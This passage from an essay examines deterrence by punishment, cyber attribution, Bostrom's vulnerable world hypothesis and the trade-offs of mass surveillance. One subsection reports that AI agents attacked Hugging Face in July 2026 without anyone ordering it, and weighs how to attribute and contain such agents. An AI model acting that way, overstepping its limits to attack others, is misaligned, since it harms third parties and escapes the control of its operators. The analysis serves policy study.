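A central body is therefore well placed to share warnings and produce one patch or vaccine for everyone, while containment has to happen locally and often automatically. Eurasia Review recommends that organizations approve temporary restrictions in advance. This division of work is much closer to decentralized defense than to central command, although someone still has to run the warning network and help organizations that have no security staff.

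Preventive surveillance also gains time, by looking for attackers before they are ready. The time gained depends on how long preparation takes. Five people would need a year to make Bostrom's imagined pathogen, which would give investigators months to notice them. The PaperCut attacker went from an empty workspace to a first victim in less than four hours.

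## Can the threat of punishment make up for weak defenses?

A defender who can't block an attack may still prevent it by making the attacker expect to suffer afterwards. Strategists call this deterrence by punishment, as distinct from deterrence by denial, in which strong defenses leave the attacker little reason to try. Cost ratios and success probabilities describe only denial. If punishment is also counted, offense is dominant only when attackers would still gain more than they lose after retaliation.

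Nuclear weapons show how much the threat of punishment can make up for weak defenses. Nuclear missiles make offense dominant against cities, whether we define dominance by an attack's chance of success or by the most damage it could do. But a state that destroyed a nuclear rival's cities would expect to lose its own. At the peak of the Cold War there were about 70,000 warheads, yet nobody has used one in war since 1945, as Bostrom notes. It is hard to say how much of this is due to deterrence and how much to luck.

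### Forces that survive a first strike

Nuclear deterrence works only if the victim can still retaliate after a surprise attack. A second-strike force is secure if enough of its weapons would survive the worst first strike to do unacceptable damage in return.

Suppose two rivals each have 100 missiles in known silos, each missile carries one warhead, and destroying a silo takes two warheads. An attacker that fires everything destroys 50 of its rival's missiles and then faces the other 50 with nothing left. If each missile carries ten warheads instead, 20 missiles can destroy all 100 silos, and the attacker still has 80 missiles in reserve. The two forces are equal in both cases, but in the second each side has a strong reason to strike first. The Hudson Institute's *The New Nuclear Age* quotes the strategist Thomas Schelling on "the fear of being a poor second for not going first" and describes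 how multiple warheads and better guidance had this effect during the Cold War.

Submarines are the usual remedy because they are hard to find and therefore hard to destroy. They would deter less if a rival could track them better, cut their links to the leaders who give the orders, or intercept their missiles. If a state had 400 warheads at sea and its rival could destroy 95 percent of them, 20 would remain. If the rival's missile defense then stopped 90 percent of those, two would arrive. Either technology alone would let through at least 20. Missile defense over a city can therefore make a first strike more tempting, and Bostrom treats a first strike that looks safe as a vulnerability in its own right.

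Deterrence also does nothing to limit the harm when it fails. If it had a 1 percent chance of failing each year, it would have only a 37 percent chance of lasting a century.

### The deterrence condition

Retaliation requires knowing who attacked. Edwards (2017) notes that the source of a massive nuclear strike is easy to identify, but that countries have reason to exaggerate how well they can trace cyberattacks.

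Let G be what an attacker expects to gain after paying for the attack, P the harm that punishment would do to it, and q the probability of attribution, assuming the defender punishes whoever it identifies. The threat deters the attack if

q × P > G

If an attacker gains 10 from an attack and the punishment is 50, the threat deters the attack only if q, the probability of attribution, exceeds 20 percent. If the punishment is 12, q must exceed 83 percent. If the punishment is smaller than the gain, even perfect attribution isn't enough to deter the attack.

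In the running example, an attacker who values success at $2 billion expects a net gain of $1 million from each attempt. A one in ten chance of a penalty above $10 million would therefore deter it, if the defender punishes failed attempts as well as successful ones. If the defender punishes only successes, which are one attempt in 1,000, the penalty has to exceed $10 billion at the same one in ten chance. Investigating foiled attacks may therefore deter attackers far more than threatening to punish only successful ones.

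A 20 percent chance of losing 50 probably deters more than a 2 percent chance of losing 500, although the formula treats them as equal. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, concludes from research on crime that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of the punishment. Governments may weigh such risks differently from criminals, but others may not believe a very severe threat, since few governments would start a war over stolen files. *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* points out that a state need not answer a cyberattack by cyber means, so it can threaten sanctions, prosecution, or another penalty it would be willing to impose.

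### The covert adversary

Cryptographers have built a similar trade-off into a definition of security. Their protocols let parties who don't trust one another compute something from their private data, such as which customers two firms share, without revealing anything else. Protocols that protected against every kind of cheating were slow, and the fast ones assumed that everyone follows the rules. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2010) proposed an intermediate case, the covert adversary, who will cheat only if the risk of getting caught is low enough to be worth taking. They think this describes many companies and governments.

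A protocol has a deterrence factor ε if a party whose strategy would succeed in cheating with probability p gets caught with probability at least ε × p. In one such protocol, the first party sends several scrambled copies of the calculation, and the second opens all but one to check them. If one of ten copies is rigged, the cheating goes undetected only if that copy is the one left unopened. With ten copies and a matching safeguard for the inputs, the deterrence factor is about 90 percent; with three copies and a matching safeguard, it is 50 percent.

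Punishment can deter cheating even when most of it goes undetected. Damgård, Geisler and Nielsen (2009), in *From Passive to Covert Security at Low Cost*, describe a method that catches cheating only one time in four. It takes roughly twice the resources of the protocol it builds on, which protects private data only if everybody follows the rules. If the gain from cheating is 10 and the punishment is 50, deterrence requires a 20 percent chance of being caught, and this method provides 25 percent.

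The strictest version of Aumann and Lindell's definition also takes away the gain from anyone caught. Without that, they remark, the protocol resembles a law that lets captured bank robbers keep the money. If attackers keep the gain only when they escape, the condition becomes

q × P > (1 − q) × G

The threshold in the example then falls from 20 percent to about 17. The drop is much larger when punishment is mild. If the gain and the punishment are both 10, the threshold falls from 100 percent to 50. Stopping attackers from profiting, for instance by restoring encrypted files from a backup, can therefore substitute for a good deal of punishment.

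### When there is more than one suspect

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) gives real examples of three ways attribution can fail. Iran blamed the damage from Stuxnet on faulty parts, incompetence or domestic sabotage, and so failed to detect the attack. In 1998 the US Defense Department blamed Iraq for intrusions into military computers and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from, but the culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI that Russian hackers seemed to be after its voter database, but the intruders were testers whom the party's Michigan branch had hired.

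The model has one defender and several potential attackers. After seeing the evidence, the defender estimates how likely each suspect is to be guilty, and punishes a suspect if the benefit of punishing the attacker outweighs the risk of punishing an innocent state. Deterrence depends on how much attacking raises a state's chance of punishment. Suppose a state has a 30 percent chance of being punished if it attacks, and a 15 percent chance if nobody does, because of false alarms. If the gain from attacking is 10 and the punishment is 50, the threat appears to work under the simple condition, since 30 percent of 50 is 15, which exceeds the gain. But attacking adds only 15 percentage points to the chance of punishment, for an expected loss of 7.5, so the state does better by attacking. Punishing on weak evidence therefore weakens deterrence, because states risk punishment even if they don't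 attack.

One aggressive state also makes the others harder to deter. Suppose that countries A and B are equally likely to attack, and that B attacks and leaves evidence that is three times as likely to appear after an attack by B as after one by A. The defender is then 75 percent sure that B is guilty. If it punishes any country it is at least 60 percent sure is guilty, it punishes B. Now let A become three times as likely to attack as B. With the same evidence, the defender is only 50 percent sure that B is guilty, so it punishes nobody. B can therefore attack with less risk of punishment, and as B attacks more, the defender becomes less likely to suspect A.

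Baliga and colleagues therefore think it is a mistake to deter each rival separately. If the United States watches only Russia and China, other countries will attack more, making it easier for Russia and China to hide their own attacks among them. This effect has a limit, because suspicion depends on how likely each country is to attack compared with the others. If they all double their attacks, each is at least as suspect as before.

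An attacker can also plant evidence to frame another country. According to US authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. In the model, attackers who use such false flags tend to imitate aggressive countries and countries whose attacks are easy to trace. Sometimes an attacker's whole purpose may be to provoke retaliation. In Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks*, Baliga remarks that anyone who wanted a war between the United States and China would have a strong incentive to stage a hack that looked Chinese.

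In the model, better evidence can weaken deterrence. Suppose that country X is behind 62 of every 100 alarms of one kind, and the defender again punishes when it is at least 60 percent sure who is guilty. It therefore punishes X after every such alarm. A new forensic test then proves X's guilt in 10 of the 62 cases. X is behind 52 of the remaining 90, or 58 percent, so the defender stops punishing X for those. If X attacks, its chance of being punished has fallen from 100 percent to 16 percent, and the expected punishment from 50 to 8, which is less than a gain of 10 from attacking. X will now attack more often, until the defender suspects it enough to resume some punishment. A defender that could commit in advance to the old policy would lose nothing from the test, but it would keep punishing X for other countries' attacks.

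Detecting more attacks can backfire in a similar way if their origin is unclear. The National Interest's *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works* argues that a defender may do better not to detect such attacks, because it can then be surer about the ones it does detect. In the model, a new means of retaliation always helps deterrence if it is more destructive than anything the defender already had. A less destructive one may weaken deterrence, presumably because the defender will use it in cases where it would once have retaliated more harshly.

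These results assume that governments calculate correctly, and they don't measure how large the effects are in practice. But they show that the deterrence condition is too simple when there are several suspects.

### Are large attacks easier to trace?

In 2015 the political scientist Jon Lindsay argued that attribution tends to improve as attacks become more ambitious. A complicated operation against a valuable target takes more people, more preparation and more time inside the target's network, which gives the attacker more chances to make a revealing mistake. The victim also has more reason to investigate. A government would spend $5 million to find out who blacked out a city, but not to find out who stole $10,000. This would explain why small anonymous cyberattacks are common and large ones are rare. It also means that failing to deter petty intrusions is weak evidence that a government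 can't deter a serious attack.

The record seems to support him. In *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, Egloff finds that governments have become better at tracing cyber operations and that, contrary to the usual view, much of the significant activity has been attributed. The record can't include operations that no one noticed.

Lindsay's first reason doesn't carry over well to biology, where a small operation could do enormous harm. One person might release a pathogen that spread for weeks before anyone suspected an attack. In 1984 a religious group in Oregon sickened 751 people by putting salmonella in restaurant salad bars. The authorities recognized the outbreak as deliberate only a year later, after the group's leader accused some of his followers. In 2001 anthrax letters killed five Americans. The FBI closed that case in 2010, after concluding that the sender was an army scientist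 who had killed himself in 2008. A National Research Council committee later found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't establish where the anthrax had come from.

The FBI's long investigation fits Lindsay's second reason, that victims of serious attacks try harder to find the attacker. But the threat of punishment may do little to deter a murderer who expects to stay free for eight years, or who expects everyone to attribute the deaths to natural causes.

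Other ways of dissuading attackers depend less on finding them. *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* lists denial, norms and entanglement among these. Entanglement means that an attack would also harm the attacker. A government that holds a large amount of its rival's debt loses money if it wrecks the rival's economy, whether or not anyone learns who did it.

### Attributing what AI agents do

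AI agents pose a further problem because they can do things that no person ordered. Agents acting this way attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from July 11 to 13, 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and on July 20 OpenAI found that its own agents had likely carried it out. Attribution came nine days after the attack began, much faster than in the anthrax case. But OpenAI made this finding itself, and another developer might have kept quiet.

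To punish the right people, an investigator would have to trace the attack to particular agents, find out who was running them, and establish whether those people intended it. If nobody intended the attack, nobody weighed its gains against the punishment, so the threat can affect only how carefully developers contain and supervise their agents. Suppose better containment costs a developer $2 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a serious attack from 10 percent to 2 percent. If investigators would trace the attack to the developer half the time, containment pays for itself only if the penalty is more than $50 million.

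A government could also order an attack and then blame a runaway agent. Holding developers and operators responsible for accidents as well as deliberate attacks would make that excuse much less useful.

### Can many independent powers keep the peace?

If the threat of punishment reliably deterred attackers, a civilization might not need a central authority to stop them. According to an argument published in May 2026, many independent powers can coexist stably if attackers are more likely to get caught as their attacks grow larger or more frequent, and if they suffer for it when caught. The argument models attackers as Aumann and Lindell's covert adversaries. In this account, a large plot also involves many people, any of whom could expose it, and defenders can keep attackers uncertain about how much the defense can detect.

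Suppose an attacker gains 10 for each unit of an attack's size, each unit raises the chance of detection by 25 percentage points, up to 100 percent, and the punishment is always 50.

| Size of attack | Gain | Chance of detection | Expected punishment | Does the threat deter it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 25% | 12.5 | Yes |
| 2 | 20 | 50% | 25 | Yes |
| 4 | 40 | 100% | 50 | Yes |
| 6 | 60 | 100% | 50 | No |

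The chance of identifying an attacker can't rise above 100 percent, so if the punishment is fixed, the largest attack leaves the attacker better off even when everyone knows who did it. Punishment therefore has to grow with the size of the attack. It might, since other powers would have more reason to join in punishing whoever carried out a very large attack.

But more powers also mean more suspects. If two powers are equally likely to attack, a defender can be 60 percent sure of the culprit once the evidence favors one over the other by 1.5 to 1. With ten such powers, the evidence has to favor the culprit over each of the others by 13.5 to 1. The argument holds only if attribution improves faster than the list of suspects grows.

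One reply is that the threat of punishment deters an attacker only if the victim can survive the first blow, then find the attacker and hurt it. Whoever controlled a superintelligent AI might be able to invent a weapon that nobody had prepared for. They could also hide factories and backups from rivals underground or in space, and then have little to fear from retaliation.

The threat of punishment doesn't seem to make up for weak defenses against attacks that could destroy a rival at one blow. If the victim can't retaliate and nobody else will, the attacker goes unpunished even if everyone is certain who it was. Potential victims could hide weapons of their own, as they hide submarines now, but such weapons deter an attacker only if it still has targets they can reach.

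Surviving powers might also punish an attacker on the victim's behalf. They would want proof, and the victim might not survive to supply it. *Calling Out Cheaters* describes cryptographic protocols that give an honest party a certificate showing outsiders that someone cheated. Nobody can forge this certificate to frame an innocent party. It is hard to see what could serve as such a certificate after a pathogen is released. The May 2026 argument is therefore much more convincing for theft, sabotage and limited war than for attacks that could end a civilization.

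### Who is left

Deterrence works best on identifiable attackers who have a lot to lose. These include most governments and large companies, and criminals who attack for money if investigators usually find them.

The threat of punishment works badly on the people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual. Someone who expects to die in the attack has already accepted the worst that most courts could do. Threats may still deter their suppliers, financiers and friendly governments, who generally want to live. Denial, which means making an attack likely to fail, also has some effect, since a person willing to die for a cause may not want to die in a failed attempt. Even Aum Shinrikyo dismantled its weapons facilities when it expected a police raid. Scientists who publish something dangerous in the belief that it will help are also hard to deter, because they don't expect anyone to blame them.

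Suppose deterrence prevents 90 of the 100 yearly attempts in the running example. Successful attacks then come once a century on average instead of once a decade, which is a great improvement if the harm from each is bounded. But if one success is fatal, civilization has only a 37 percent chance of lasting the century. More threats won't prevent many of the ten yearly attempts that remain.

Deterring the other 90 takes less surveillance than catching them in advance. Investigators need records such as network logs and lists of who ordered which DNA, but they can leave most of them unread until an attack occurs. To stop the last ten attempts during preparation, investigators would have to read the records beforehand, including those of the many people who would never attack anyone.

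## When would surveillance and global governance be needed?

The case for reading everyone's records before an attack depends on what would happen without that surveillance. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, civilization will at some point acquire capabilities that make its devastation extremely likely, unless it "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition."

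That condition has three parts, and all of them hold today:

1. States can't monitor and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even in ways that more than 99 percent of people strongly oppose.
2. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when countries' vital security interests are at stake.
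3. A large number of people and states act from a wide and recognizably human range of motives. Many are largely self-interested, and a few would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Even if it is true, civilization isn't necessarily doomed, because people could change the default condition before they draw a black ball.

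### Four kinds of vulnerability

Only two of Bostrom's four types of vulnerability involve an attack, so offense dominance covers only part of what worries him.

| Type | Bostrom's example | Who causes the harm | Measures of offense dominance involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Easy nuclear weapons | A few people who want destruction | Success probability, number of capable actors, damage ceiling |
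| Type-2a | A safe nuclear first strike | A few powerful states | Deterrence, tempo |
| Type-2b | Much worse global warming | Huge numbers of people with ordinary motives | None, because nobody is attacking |
| Type-0 | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | People who mean no harm | None, because there is no attacker |

A Type-1 vulnerability depends on three measures because the expected harm is roughly the number of attempts times the chance that each succeeds times the harm of each success. Bostrom uses two imaginary technologies that are equally hard to use to show how the measures trade off. In "moderately easy nukes," five semi-skilled people need a year to make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. In "moderately easy bio-doom," a similar team needs a year to make a pathogen that kills billions after a single release.

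Suppose that 20 teams a year succeed in an attack, whether they use bombs or pathogens, and that each bomb kills 50,000 people. The bombs would kill a million people a year, but most cities would survive, and Bostrom thinks this might not quite count as a civilizational vulnerability. The first pathogen would devastate civilization. The cost of an attempt, the number of attackers and their chance of success are the same in both cases, and only the maximum damage from one attack differs.

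In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors have strong incentives to cause enormous destruction. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which submarines were easy to track, missile launches were hard to detect, and one nuclear explosion could destroy other warheads over a wide area. Whoever struck first would have survived relatively unharmed, and fear of the other side's strike could have been enough to start a war. The real Cold War may have been close to this. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, who said that for a time the United States could identify Soviet submarines by hull number and knew exactly where they were. In the deterrence condition, a safe first strike reduces the expected punishment almost to zero, while fear of the other side's strike raises the gain from attacking.

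The harm in Type-2a can also be a risk rather than a certainty. Bostrom supposes that scientists in 1945 had found a 1 percent chance that a nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years to find out whether it would. They might have gone ahead anyway, for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. He sees a similar danger in a race to build superintelligent AI, where a developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless.

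Type-0 vulnerabilities are different because even people who coordinated perfectly would use the dangerous technology, wrongly believing that its benefits outweighed its risks. In Bostrom's example, a particle accelerator starts a process that turns the Earth into an exotic form of matter. Physicists have calculated that the chance of this is negligible, but their calculations could be wrong.

Bostrom's example of a Type-2b vulnerability is a climate so sensitive that emissions would warm the Earth by 15 or 20°C. No single driver or farmer does noticeable harm, but together they destroy civilization. He suggests that an action that saved each person less than 1 percent of their annual income might tempt half the world's population, even if civilization couldn't survive half the population doing it. A world could therefore be vulnerable even if it favored defense by every measure.

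### Why restraint, persuasion and threats aren't enough

Restraint is hard to maintain because the people who know what to avoid have to tell others. Bostrom imagines that Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had discovered that a bomb needed only glass, metal and a battery. Few colleagues would agree to stop publishing unless Szilard explained the danger, but explaining it would spread the secret. If a government banned nuclear physics, expelled students and professors would wonder what was so dangerous, and some of them would work it out. Confiscating all the glass and batteries would also be hard.

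Scientists have rarely tried to censor themselves, and Bostrom thinks their attempts have mostly failed. A debate among researchers over whether to publish certain bird flu results drew more attention to them than quiet publication would have. A general halt to invention would require nearly everyone in the world to stop inventing, and Bostrom thinks the resulting permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. But he supports avoiding particularly dangerous research, such as using lasers to enrich uranium, which might slightly lower the price of nuclear energy but would make bombs easier to build.

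Changing people's motives works poorly against Type-1 vulnerabilities. If one person can devastate civilization, the number of people who want to must fall to zero, and halving it would reduce the overall risk only slightly. Persuasion is more promising for Type-2a, because only a few governments have to change. A safe first strike would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. For Type-2b, suppose that saving 1 percent of income is enough to tempt half of people to act harmfully. If people became twice as altruistic, it would take a saving of 2 percent to tempt that many, but this would prevent disaster only if the actual saving were between 1 and 2 percent.

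Deterrence fails against people who will accept any punishment, even if they are certain to be caught. Bostrom therefore considers two remedies to be general enough to rely on. Preventive policing would stop individuals and small groups, including those who can't be deterred. Global governance would stop states from attacking, racing or polluting when they have strong reasons to.

Type-1 vulnerabilities mainly require policing, but if one release of a pathogen could kill billions, every country would have to take part. Bostrom compares a country that refused, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates. Type-2a vulnerabilities require global governance, which could, for example, order all nuclear weapons dismantled and enforce the order with inspections.

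Type-2b also needs governance, because some states would leave the costly work to others. It usually needs little surveillance, since dangerous emissions build up slowly and governments can punish polluters afterwards. Neither surveillance nor global governance deals directly with Type-0, because a world government could make the same honest mistake as a laboratory. More caution could help, provided less cautious people didn't rush ahead with the same technology.

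### The High-tech Panopticon

To show what thorough policing might involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon." Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI interprets the video and sound in real time. If something looks suspicious, a human "freedom officer" watches the feed and can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a drone or the police. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide names and faces until an investigation needs them. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers how people might use such a system.

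He calculates that monitoring everyone would take less than 1 percent of world output if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year. For 8 billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. He doesn't claim that anyone could run such a system at that price today. He thinks the system might pay for itself by nearly eliminating many crimes and so reducing the cost of police, courts and prisons.

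The Panopticon does very badly on the cost ratio used to judge other defenses. If one person in a million is plotting an attack, there are 8,000 plotters, and the system's $1.1 trillion cost comes to about $140 million for each of them. If each plotter spends $1 million, as in the running example, the cost ratio is 1:140 in favor of offense. The Panopticon could still be worth buying, because preventing billions of deaths is worth far more than $1.1 trillion. It would be far too expensive as protection against the attacks in the running example if each success did $1 billion of damage, since the expected loss there is only $100 million a year.

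### Is 99.9 percent accuracy enough?

Surveillance can miss plotters or flag innocent people. Suppose a system is 99.9 percent accurate in both respects. It would catch 7,992 of the 8,000 plotters and miss 8. It would also flag about 8 million innocent people, or roughly 1,000 for each plotter it catches. The next table shows the results for other levels of accuracy, assuming the system's mistakes are independent.

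| Accuracy both ways | Plotters missed on average | Chance of missing at least one | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 80 | almost 100% | 80 million |
| 99.9% | 8 | 99.97% | 8 million |
| 99.99% | 0.8 | 55% | 800,000 |
| 99.999% | 0.08 | 8% | 80,000 |
| 99.9999% | 0.008 | 0.8% | 8,000 |

Whether stopping 99.9 percent of plotters is enough depends on the damage ceiling. If each of 8,000 plotters would kill 500,000 people, the system reduces the toll from 4 billion to 4 million, far below Bostrom's threshold for devastation. If each would release a pathogen that killed billions, at least one would almost certainly get through. The system's miss rate would have to be about a thousand times lower to keep that risk below 1 percent, even for a single group of 8,000.

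Other defenses can make up much of the difference. If each plotter who escapes detection still has only one chance in 1,000 of succeeding, the chance that any of the eight succeeds is also about 0.8 percent. But if 8,000 new plotters appeared every year, 800 would escape detection over a century, and the chance that at least one succeeded would be 55 percent. Surveillance and defense together would have to be far better than this against an attack that nobody could survive.

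A plotter's preparation time matters as much as the accuracy of surveillance. Suppose the system has a 5 percent chance each day of noticing a plotter's preparations, independently of other days. Someone who needs a year would escape notice less than once in 100 million times, while someone who can make a bomb in an afternoon would escape 95 percent of the time. Surveillance would therefore work much better against a year-long project like "moderately easy bio-doom" than against a recipe that anyone can follow in a day. The calculation is too optimistic if some plotters know how to look normal every day.

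Daily monitoring also gives the system more chances to flag innocent people. If it wrongly flags one innocent person in 1,000 each day, it will flag nearly a third of innocent people at least once a year.

Bostrom suggests that ordinary citizens could check the alarms. The system would send an anonymized version of the video to 100 randomly chosen people and pass it to the authorities if at least ten thought it needed investigation. Suppose each reviewer has a 2 percent chance of wrongly voting to investigate an innocent person and a 50 percent chance of voting to investigate a plotter. If they judge independently, nearly all the plotters would remain under suspicion, along with fewer than 300 of the 8 million innocent people. This would require 800 million individual reviews.

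However, some innocent work looks dangerous to many reviewers. If 1 percent of the people flagged were chemists or biologists whose work alarmed 30 percent of reviewers, about 80,000 of these scientists would still be under suspicion. More reviewers wouldn't help, because the same footage would mislead them too. They also couldn't find the eight plotters whom the system never flagged.

The harm a false alarm does depends on the response to it. Bostrom thinks that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. A system that is 99.9 percent accurate flags a thousand innocent people for every real plotter, so using it alone to decide whom to imprison would be indefensible even by that standard. Milder responses are easier to justify, such as denying suspects access to dangerous equipment or making only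 people on a watch list wear the tags.

They could also monitor only the people able to carry out an attack, if there are few of them. Bostrom recommends starting with such partial measures, including background checks in certain laboratories, tracking of key materials, and better protection for whistleblowers. Universal surveillance would be needed only if an attack was very destructive, almost anyone could carry it out, and no affordable defense could stop it. It would work only if preparations for an attack took long enough and looked different enough from ordinary life for someone to notice.

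### A reason for such powers

Bostrom says that the possibility of a black ball is a reason for stronger policing and global governance, and that the more likely the vulnerable world hypothesis is, the more this reason should count, in rough proportion. He explicitly leaves open whether these measures would be desirable overall, although readers often take the Panopticon as his recommendation. He says almost nothing about the downsides because he considers them well known.

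Whether surveillance would do more good than harm depends on how much it would reduce the risk of devastation and how much it would increase the risk of tyranny. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the world is vulnerable, and that if it is, surveillance would prevent devastation half the time. Surveillance would then reduce the risk of devastation by 10 percentage points. If it also raised the risk of a permanent world tyranny by 15 points, and tyranny was just as bad as devastation, it would do more harm than good. Nobody knows the real figures with much confidence.

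The argument also supports only narrow powers. Policing would have to stop acts that nearly everyone condemns, and global governance would have to settle disputes that could otherwise devastate civilization. Neither purpose requires governments to watch for tax evasion or political dissent. But Bostrom adds that a superpower strong enough to impose order in an emergency would satisfy the hypothesis as well as a legitimate world institution would. Many people who accept his reasoning about pathogens would reject that.

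Waiting until a black ball appears could be too late. A laboratory might publish a result, and a blogger might explain a week later how anyone could use it for mass murder. Governments would then have hours or days to set up surveillance systems that take years to build. International agreement could take even longer, as the slow progress of nuclear disarmament suggests.

Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He quotes Sanchez's warning that such an architecture would be "difficult to dismantle" and too powerful a tool in the wrong hands. He replies that a careful project started in calm times might keep a government from rushing to build a worse one in a crisis. But he also points out that the careful project could show other governments how to build systems without its safeguards.

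### Is the danger real?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 blog post, he says he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more and more harm with guns, germs, hacking or anything else. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly's claim that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, who found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do. On one index, nuclear bombs and AK-47 rifles are about equally lethal per dollar. Heavier weapons also need large support teams.

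The index counts what a weapon costs to build, but a reader of the post pointed out that a thief doesn't pay that cost. More importantly, the hypothesis is about a sudden discovery, which past trends might not reveal. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, predicted "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off. Evidence on hacking has also changed since 2018. The UK's AI Security Institute has measured rapid growth in what AI models can do without expert help, although it measures skill rather than damage.

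Hanson's doubts still weaken Bostrom's case for surveillance. If many decades of new technology haven't made small groups more destructive, Bostrom's hypothesis is less likely to be true. Hanson also warns that planning around extreme cases tends to produce bad policy, since it is as easy to imagine unlikely disasters that call for less government as ones that call for more. He wants researchers to look for new dangers of governance as carefully as Bostrom looks for new benefits.

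### Who would control the system?

A global surveillance state could become a catastrophe. Maxwell Tabarrok argues in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* that such a state would first have to stay in power, which would give it reason to crush dissent, blame unpopular groups for its failures, and hold back any invention that might create rivals. Governments have killed their own citizens on a huge scale. A global state might also seek out dangerous technology to keep its lead. For example, Bostrom suggests that a global institution could keep nuclear weapons in case a country tried to rebuild an arsenal, and the Panopticon needs an AI system that watches everyone and can bring in armed police.

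Tabarrok adds that a government with the power to solve a problem won't necessarily solve it. Many governments subsidize farming and fossil fuels despite the environmental damage, because the subsidies please well-organized groups. A world government would face similar pressures, and no rival would be left to show that another policy worked better. Bostrom partly agrees, and warns that if a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, political progress might end permanently.

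Some commenters reply that Tabarrok exaggerates what Bostrom recommends. One adds that strong surveillance might be needed only for certain activities during an unusually dangerous period, and so wouldn't require a permanent global state. This seems to be the best reply, but it holds only if people can end the surveillance afterwards, and the officials who run it may always see some new danger as a reason to continue.

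The critics also disagree with Tabarrok about whether surveillance is necessary. He thinks vaccines, protective equipment or drugs could stop even a terrible pathogen. A commenter answers that a pathogen these defenses could stop wouldn't devastate civilization by default, and so wouldn't be a black ball. The commenter is right, but this makes the need for surveillance largely a matter of definition. We can't learn from Bostrom's definitions how many dangerous technologies will turn out to have no good defense, which is the practical question.

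### Could surveillance create more plotters?

Ćirković thinks totalitarian surveillance could radicalize people, and fears a vicious circle in which governments respond to the new plotters with still more surveillance. If one successful attack is fatal, even radicalization too limited to cancel the benefit of surveillance could undo a safety margin. A system built to miss 0.008 plotters out of 8,000 would miss ten times as many if there were 80,000.

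He doesn't accuse Bostrom of favoring totalitarianism, and agrees that surveillance might be necessary if the world turned out to be dangerous enough. But he wants governments to try other measures first, including programs to deradicalize potential attackers and a map of possible technologies showing which lines of research lead to black balls. He compares the map to a mechanic's mental picture of how a car's parts fit together, which lets the mechanic find a fault without constantly watching every part.

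A good map of the dangers would make it possible to restrict a few lines of research instead of watching everybody. But researchers couldn't draw much of it in advance if the dangers depend on science that nobody yet understands. Attackers could also use the map to decide where to look, and Bostrom notes that assessing risks can increase them in this way. Whoever held the map might have to keep part of it secret, which would be difficult for the same reasons that Szilard's secret was difficult to keep.

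### Surveillance that protects privacy

Limiting what the people in charge can see and do might reduce some of these dangers. Bostrom mentions "structured transparency," in which several independent parties must give permission before a surveillance system operates, and each decision maker sees only the information they need. Cryptography already makes some of this possible. For example, police looking for phones that were near several crime scenes can compare encrypted lists of phone numbers and learn only the numbers that appear on every list.

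Requiring several people's permission makes abuse harder but can also delay or block a legitimate response. Suppose five independent guardians hold keys to the system, and each has a 10 percent chance of being corrupt enough to approve an abuse and a 10 percent chance of wrongly blocking a real emergency search. If all five must agree, the chance of abuse is one in 100,000, but a real search fails 41 percent of the time. If any three are enough, the chance of each type of failure is about 0.9 percent. These figures depend on the guardians being independent, so they would be of little use if one government appointed all five.

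Nielsen proposes a more ambitious goal he calls "provably beneficial surveillance." Such a system would detect and suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as those people have now, including many kinds of privacy and the freedom to develop most science. By "provable" he means very strong guarantees, using proofs where they apply and practical safeguards elsewhere. He doesn't expect a mathematical proof that a system will behave well in the real world.

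He has no finished design, and he would be extremely hesitant to accept Bostrom's version. He is optimistic because people have tried so little. Governments have mostly designed surveillance to serve themselves, with little outside oversight or competition, and have given few tasks to people with different motives. He sees the messaging app Signal as a hint of what designers can do when they put users first. He also notes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about most citizens, yet seems to have done individuals relatively little harm.

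The comparison with Apple is only mildly reassuring. Apple can't arrest anyone, as Nielsen recognizes, and customers who distrust it can buy another phone. A system meant to stop every plotter couldn't let people leave. Nielsen thinks surveillance is naturally a monopoly, so competition may be hard to introduce, although rival organizations could still audit the system or review its alarms. Cryptography can stop an official from secretly reading a file, but a government could still change the law on who holds the keys.

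## What can decentralized defensive technology secure?

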